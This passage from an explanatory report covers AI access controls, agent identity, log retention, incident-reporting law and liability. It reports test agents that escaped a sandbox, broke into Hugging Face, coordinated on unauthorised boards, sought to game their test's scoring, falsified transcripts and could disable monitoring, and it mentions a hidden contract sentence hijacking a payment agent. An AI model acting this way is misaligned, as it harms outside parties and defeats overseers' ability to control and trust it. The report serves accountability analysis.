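| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable agencies, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

These levels would let a customer or government compare developers, but no leading developer appears to have stated in 2026 which one it meets. SL5 still seems some way off. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is only a first revision. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but expects this to become rarer.

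Keeping weights inside a data centre lets a developer limit how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. At 1 gigabyte per second, a thief could copy it in about 17 minutes. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte per second, the copy would take more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice, but the cap would not stop someone from physically stealing a disk.

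It also does little to protect the methods used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of these methods can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The paper lists 44 ways to obtain them and proposes a separate set of five levels.

### Wider capabilities for verified users

A developer can give one customer looser safeguards without changing the model. Security specialists want this because a model that refuses to write attack code is less useful for testing a company's defences. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that defenders should have wide access to advanced capabilities, but that this access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

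Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with two.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
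| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids or interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks and writing exploits, with specialised cyber models | Organisations |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised credentials, such as an industry accreditation, must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs two testers with offensive security certificates and evidence of recent work. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key whose secret nobody can copy to another device.

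Anthropic can check a registration number or a certificate with whoever issued it. For other requirements, such as company-controlled devices and background checks on staff, it asks the applicant to attest that they are in place. An applicant with lax security could therefore pass by overstating its controls, at least until something went wrong.

Even after a company is approved, an administrator in most business accounts must assign the capabilities to particular roles, projects or workspaces. If a customer exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, every workspace loses the extra access until the number of users is back within the limit. This enforces least privilege more firmly than a written policy, because the customer notices the lost access immediately.

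The biology programmes also cover how an institution supervises its staff. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged roles, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life sciences, became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic developed its own life sciences programme with the US government.

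### What the developer keeps, and who is left out

Verified users give up some privacy. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that data is kept for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The cyber programme also requires, by default, that people can review what automated monitoring flags. Thirty days is enough to catch misuse in progress, but many attacks come to light later, when the developer may have deleted any prompts it did not flag.

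Companies with confidential data have pressed for alternatives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This works well against a rogue employee or a stolen account, but much less well if the organisation itself is misusing the model, because the reviewers work for that organisation.

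Independent specialists lose the most from these rules. Individuals can get Anthropic's lowest access tier but not the two tiers for offensive work, and OpenAI does not accept individual applications for Daybreak Red. OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations. OpenAI turns away under-18s and does not offer Daybreak in every region. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists other reasons for refusal, including an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to share access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police bodies.

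Access also depends on where an organisation is based. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. The company works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access, and the government also helps choose the "trusted partners" that get some models before release. A European bank that wants to test an interbank payment system at this level therefore depends partly on the judgment of a foreign government.

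### Why an agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to connect an agent to a bank's systems is to give it a loan officer's password. But then no one can tell from the log whether the officer or the agent took an action. If a loan goes to a fraudster, the officer can blame the agent, and the bank cannot disprove it. The bank also cannot cut off the agent without locking out the officer.

NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people commonly share credentials with agents. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. The post also criticises long-lived API keys, which programs use to call online services. Such a key proves only that the caller has a copy of it. If a seven-day key leaks at a random moment in its life, the thief can use it for three and a half days on average, compared with two and a half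 minutes for a five-minute credential. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access, part of its cyber programme, on 15 December 2026.

The agency set out its plans in February. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, suggest building example systems from commercial products to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. They want to explore five areas:

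- identifying agents, so that systems can tell them from people
- authorising what each agent may do
- linking an agent to the user who delegated a task to it
- logging its actions under its own identity
- tracking where its prompts and data came from

Most of the technology for controlling access exists. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, and OAuth issues tokens that permit particular actions. SCIM creates and removes accounts across systems. Next Generation Access Control handles attribute-based rules and delegation.

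The concept paper leaves some hard questions open. One is how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will need. Another concerns what an agent can reveal by combining data. For example, an officer may be allowed to see salaries by branch and a list of staff by branch, but if a branch has only one employee, the two together reveal that person's salary.

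The project would also cover only agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control. If an applicant's personal AI assistant fills in the bank's form using the applicant's password, the bank may not realise it is dealing with an agent.

The project has moved slowly. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses. In November, the NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, still described the project as potential on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project may influence banks anyway. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often shape what financial supervisors expect.

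### One payment from officer to tool

Suppose a loan officer asks the agent to pay out an approved loan of €8,000. With separate identities, the permissions could work like this:

1. The officer signs in with a hardware key. Her role lets her release approved loans of up to €20,000 at her branch.
2. She gives the agent the task. The bank's authorisation server checks her permission and issues the agent a token that names both of them. The token allows one payment of €8,000 on this loan and expires after five minutes.
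3. The agent asks a document agent to confirm that the applicant has signed the contract. The server issues that agent a narrower token, which lets it read the contract and nothing else.
4. The loan agent sends its own token to the payment tool. The tool checks the expiry time, the amount and the loan, and makes the agent prove that it holds the secret key tied to the token. It then pays the account that the bank has already verified, and logs both the officer and the agent.

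The payment has to fall within what the officer may do, what the agent may do and what this task requires:

*P*(payment) ⊆ *P*(officer) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(task)

If the bank had limited the agent to payments of up to €5,000, the tool would refuse this payment, even though the officer may release €20,000. It would also refuse a €50,000 transfer to another account if a hidden sentence in the contract caused the agent to attempt one. But permissions cannot improve the agent's judgment. If a doctored payslip leads it to approve the wrong loan, the permission checks will not catch the error, because every token in the chain will be valid.

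When an agent needs more access than its token allows, SpruceID, a digital identity company, suggests that the agent send a request to a human or another authorised agent, written so that someone can understand it later without the surrounding conversation. This is sensible if such requests are rare. If 2 per cent of the loan agent's 50,000 daily runs needed approval, officers would receive 1,000 requests a day and spend over eight hours on them, at 30 seconds each. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. The log would then name who approved each request but provide little evidence that they had considered it.

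### Who can read the logs?

In ordinary operation, the people with an interest in the loan agent's logs have very different access under EU law.

| Reader | Main reason to read | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the bank) | Supervise the agent and handle complaints | All logs under its control, subject to data protection law |
| Provider (the vendor) | Find faults and monitor the product | Logs it holds, and others if the contract allows |
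| Regulator | Check compliance | Logs under the provider's control, on a reasoned request |
| Researcher | Look for patterns, such as unfair refusals | Whatever the bank agrees to share |
| Affected person | Understand and challenge a decision | Own personal data and an explanation, not the whole log |

Researchers have the weakest position. The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms, but the AI Act gives them no similar right to a bank's logs. This matters because a single applicant cannot see whether an agent refuses one neighbourhood more often than another, and the bank may prefer not to check. The bank could let approved researchers analyse the logs on its own computers and take away only totals.

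The refused woman has a right to the data about her, which should include the income of 3,400 that the agent read. The AI Act also gives her a right to an explanation of the main elements of the decision, so the bank should have to tell her about the minimum of 4,000 too. She might not learn who had raised the minimum.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S. A man who was both an employee and a customer discovered that colleagues had looked at his customer data, and he asked who they were. The Court held that he could learn when and why they had looked at it. He could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and the bank then had to take the employees' rights into account.

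A bank can answer such a request only if it logs who reads its records as well as who changes them. Otherwise an employee could look up a neighbour's salary and there would be no record of it.

### Surveillance and control over access

Identity checks and retained prompts create files on people who have done nothing wrong. A security researcher's prompts may describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed, and the developer can link those prompts to the researcher's passport. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* (2026), a repost from a developer forum, repeated an accusation that OpenAI, the US government and the identity-checking company Persona had built an "identity surveillance machine". The post does not prove this, but the files are a risk either way because hackers can steal them and governments can demand them. Anthropic treats the risk of compelled access as a reason to refuse some applicants,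 and its own records carry a similar risk.

Monitoring will also expose many more innocent users than guilty ones. Suppose 10 of 100,000 verified users are planning an attack, and the monitoring flags 90 per cent of the attackers and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so more than 99 per cent of the users whose work reviewers read would be innocent.

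The reply is that nobody can be held to account for an attack from an anonymous account. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a commentator's post, compares Anthropic's programme to the "know your customer" rules for banks, which verify customers' identities, learn what normal activity looks like and examine risky customers more closely. Without such checks, if someone used a model to break into a hospital, the developer's records might show exactly how it happened but not who did it.

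This argument supports identity checks for a short list of dangerous capabilities, but gives little reason to check everyone. It is also weaker where open-weight models such as Kimi K3 offer the same help, because anyone can run them without an identity check. Once open models match a capability, developers should drop the checks for it, since they then burden defenders without stopping attackers. Developers can also narrow the checks. Since September, Anthropic has let ordinary users of Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them.

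The comparison with banks works less well for the concentration of power. Lawmakers wrote the banks' rules and supervisors check how banks apply them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI write their own rules for access and decide who meets them. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has apologised for a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed some Daybreak Blue users' access and asked them to reapply.

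An outside appeals body could review refusals without making the detailed checks public. Developers could also publish how many applicants they reject, by country and type of organisation. That would show whether independent researchers and foreign companies are losing access because they pose real risks or because they are harder to verify.

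## What do records contribute after something goes wrong?

Identity checks and permissions make harm less likely. When harm happens anyway, somebody has to detect it, preserve the records, notify the right people, investigate, establish who was responsible and provide a remedy. Any of these steps could fail for the refused loan applicant.

| Step | What the bank's records contribute | How the step can fail |
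|---|---|---|
| Detection | A jump in refusals under configuration 219 | Nobody looks at the figures |
| Preservation | The entries themselves, if the bank stops deleting them in time | The vendor deletes its share after six months |
| Notification | The time at which the bank learned of the problem | The law does not cover this kind of incident |
| Investigation | The old and new minimum income, and the unapproved change request | Investigators cannot get the records, or cannot read them all |
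| Attribution | The employee's account, and the permissions behind it | Several firms each hold part of the story |
| Remedy | A list of everyone refused under the wrong limit | Those people have no legal claim |

### Reporting deadlines

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it causes death, seriously harms health, property or the environment, or seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also count, so a loan agent that illegally discriminated could trigger a report. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" at developers of the largest models.

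| Law | Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Serious incident | 15 days after the company becomes aware of it |
| AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

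The EU deadlines are outer limits, because the European Commission's *Article 73* requires a report as soon as the provider has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the first report may be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate promptly. It may not alter the system in ways that could affect the analysis without first informing the authorities. The bank's vendor, for example, would have to inform the authorities before replacing a faulty payslip reader.

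Article 73 will have little practical effect on lenders before December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to credit scoring. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the Commission's guidance on incident reports as a draft.

Under both laws, the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident. A company that monitors its systems badly therefore gets more time than one that monitors them well, and if it never notices the incident, it never has to report it. Separate monitoring duties are meant to prevent this, but an authority can enforce them only if it learns of the incident some other way.

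The first incident report to California can be very short. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the reporting form covers the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain these reports, but the state will publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027.

### What authorities can demand

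A European authority that wants more than the initial report can require the provider of a high-risk system to hand over its technical documentation and the logs under its control. It can also examine the data used to train and test the system. It can access the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and only after it has exhausted the other tests and documents or found them insufficient.

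Source code would help an investigator who suspects that the payslip reader drops a digit. It would help much less with the language model, whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, which is often more useful than reading its code.

American investigators rely more on general powers. A state attorney general can subpoena a company's records even if no AI law required the company to report anything, and this power proved important in the summer of 2026.

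### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

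Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and its records showed more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reported. Five days later, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that the agents were its own. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted.

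A complete log helps with detection only if a person or a program checks it in time to act. OpenAI had plenty of records. Warning signs had appeared weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company later reported that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

### What outsiders could establish

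The embedded assessment at OpenAI in July and August concerned this break-in. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research carried it out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two main sources: more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

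At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could learn a lot about the attackers from these, but little about how many other agents knew of the attack and stayed out of it. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some the investigators already had.

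The investigators then checked whether their dataset was still missing any agents. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the dataset covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. With a sample of 100, one can be 95 per cent confident that coverage is above 95 per cent only if at most one message remains untraced.

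They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. The records also changed the explanation for the attack. Early accounts described an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents' messages and reasoning suggested that most wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program. Written reasoning from a single agent is weak evidence, but it is more convincing here because hundreds of agents gave similar reasons and discussed them with each other.

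Several things stayed uncertain:

- **Tampering.** Over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. All the ones the investigators found were obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- **Missing activity.** They estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts broke off early, and some communication took place elsewhere.
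- **Timing.** The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.
- **The analysis.** The AI agents that did much of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

The investigators had little choice but to use AI. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts had been only that long, one person would have needed about 36 working years to read them all.

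The doubt about tampering arises partly because OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it, so they could have edited messages before OpenAI copied them. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely because they saw no agent succeed in deleting a message. Hashes of the messages, lodged regularly with an outside party, could have shown whether anyone had altered the older ones.

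Because OpenAI had locked away the main model, the investigators could not test what had caused its behaviour. They did have one outside check on the transcripts, which matched Hugging Face's report that it cut off the attackers on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that, except where they noted it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting. A lawyer for the policy group Encode AI told the news site Mission Local that the report was good but hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. Seven hundred transcripts of agents attacking a company cannot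 show which managers had seen the warning signs, and an investigator needs emails, meeting notes and the power to question people to find that out.

### The legal aftermath

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, the state's reporting law. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

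Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that this gets the order wrong, because a company often cannot tell whether an incident meets such conditions until somebody has investigated it. The timing of this case supports them, since the official gave the state's view 16 days before METR published evidence that agents had tried to tamper with their own records. That evidence might not have changed the answer, because it is still debatable whether the incident showed a higher risk of catastrophe, but a state has less to judge by when it receives no report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now supports stricter rules.

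Other authorities used their general powers. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California served its own on 30 September. A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September. The group argues that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", while OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

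California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the investigation revealed dozens of incidents that voluntary disclosure had not.

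The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could count many more, such as one per misled customer, but the court orders probably matter more to the company.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint uses the company's openness against it by citing OpenAI's own report that internal agents could disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that they should write less down. Courts and legislators could reduce that risk by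 lowering penalties for developers that disclose problems promptly and raising them for those that conceal them.

The European Commission sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, but it exempts research activities, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing.

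### Records in a product liability case

Victims can also sue, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make this easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans, and it misses a patient's tumour. The patient normally has to prove that the system was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Most of the evidence is with the manufacturer, so the directive gives her some help:

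1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a radiologist's opinion that the tumour was clearly visible.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, for example the log entry for her scan, the software version and reports of similar errors. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
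3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

The presumption makes it risky to withhold a damaging log, but the patient still has to prove her injury and its cause. If the damage is typical of the defect, the court will presume the cause as well.

The patient's case is harder if the manufacturer has already deleted the log, because the evidence may no longer be "at its disposal". The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, but she generally has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right can last ten years from when the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. Two other rules may help her. The court presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this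 kind of damage, and the directive's recitals mention products that lack legally required logging. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely.

The woman who was refused a loan could not use the directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Hugging Face could not use it either, because only individuals can claim. The Commission had proposed similar disclosure rights for claims based on fault, in a separate AI Liability Directive, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

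### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office cases show the harm that can follow when judges trust a computer's records too readily. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. It showed shortfalls that the self-employed sub-postmasters who ran many of these branches could not explain. Over about 16 years, the Post Office and other prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions in cases that involved Horizon evidence. Many people went to prison or lost their homes.

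Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament abolished that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters could hardly produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the information about Horizon's faults.

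In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had resisted disclosing a log of known errors that Fujitsu had kept all along. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024.

A system can be right almost all the time and still provide poor evidence of a crime. Suppose 12,000 branches submit monthly accounts, and the software wrongly reports a large shortfall in one account in 10,000. It would produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft caused another ten, nearly 60 per cent of the reported shortfalls would be false. The court should therefore ask what share of reported shortfalls are real, because the software's overall accuracy does not show this.

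The same applies to the bank's log. Before relying on an entry, a court should review the system's known errors, find out who could alter the entry, and compare it with a record someone else kept. A hash chain would not have exposed Horizon's miscalculations. The Product Liability Directive allocates the risk better than the English presumption did, because withholding evidence hurts the case of the party that holds it.

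### Do audit trails make anyone accountable?

A record often shows what happened without showing why. METR's investigators knew what hundreds of agents had done and what reasons the agents gave in writing, but not how training had led to this behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. An in-depth investigation would need training records and access to the model as well as logs of the incident.

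The law does not always require an explanation of why a system failed, however. A patient can win compensation without explaining what inside the model caused it to miss her tumour, and a supervisor can order a bank to reopen wrongly refused applications before anyone has found the cause. An explanation matters more for preventing the next incident and for punishments that depend on what somebody knew or intended.

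Responsibility may also be spread across several firms. Suppose a developer updates its model, the vendor of the loan agent does not repeat its tests, and the bank lets the agent refuse applicants without review. Each firm's log might show that it followed its contract, even though the three firms' choices together harmed applicants. Shared identifiers would let an investigator follow one application through all three systems, but someone would still have to decide who bears the loss.

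The Product Liability Directive sensibly lets a victim claim the full amount from any of the companies liable for damage it covers. A patient with €90,000 in damages could sue the maker of the scanning system and leave it to recover a share from the supplier of a faulty component. The maker would need good records to prove the supplier's part, which gives it a reason to keep them and to demand them from its suppliers. For a wrongly refused loan, which the directive doesn't cover, that incentive has to come from contracts and the AI Act's division of duties, which provide it less reliably.

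Logs can also lead people to blame whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. An in-car camera had recorded the safety driver looking down, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

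The car's data showed that its sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. US accident investigators criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of its drivers. With only the video from inside the car, they would have had much less evidence against the company.

The bank's log records which employee raised the minimum income. An investigator should also ask for the history of the bank's access rules, which shows who allowed one person to change a lending limit alone and whether anyone had warned against it.
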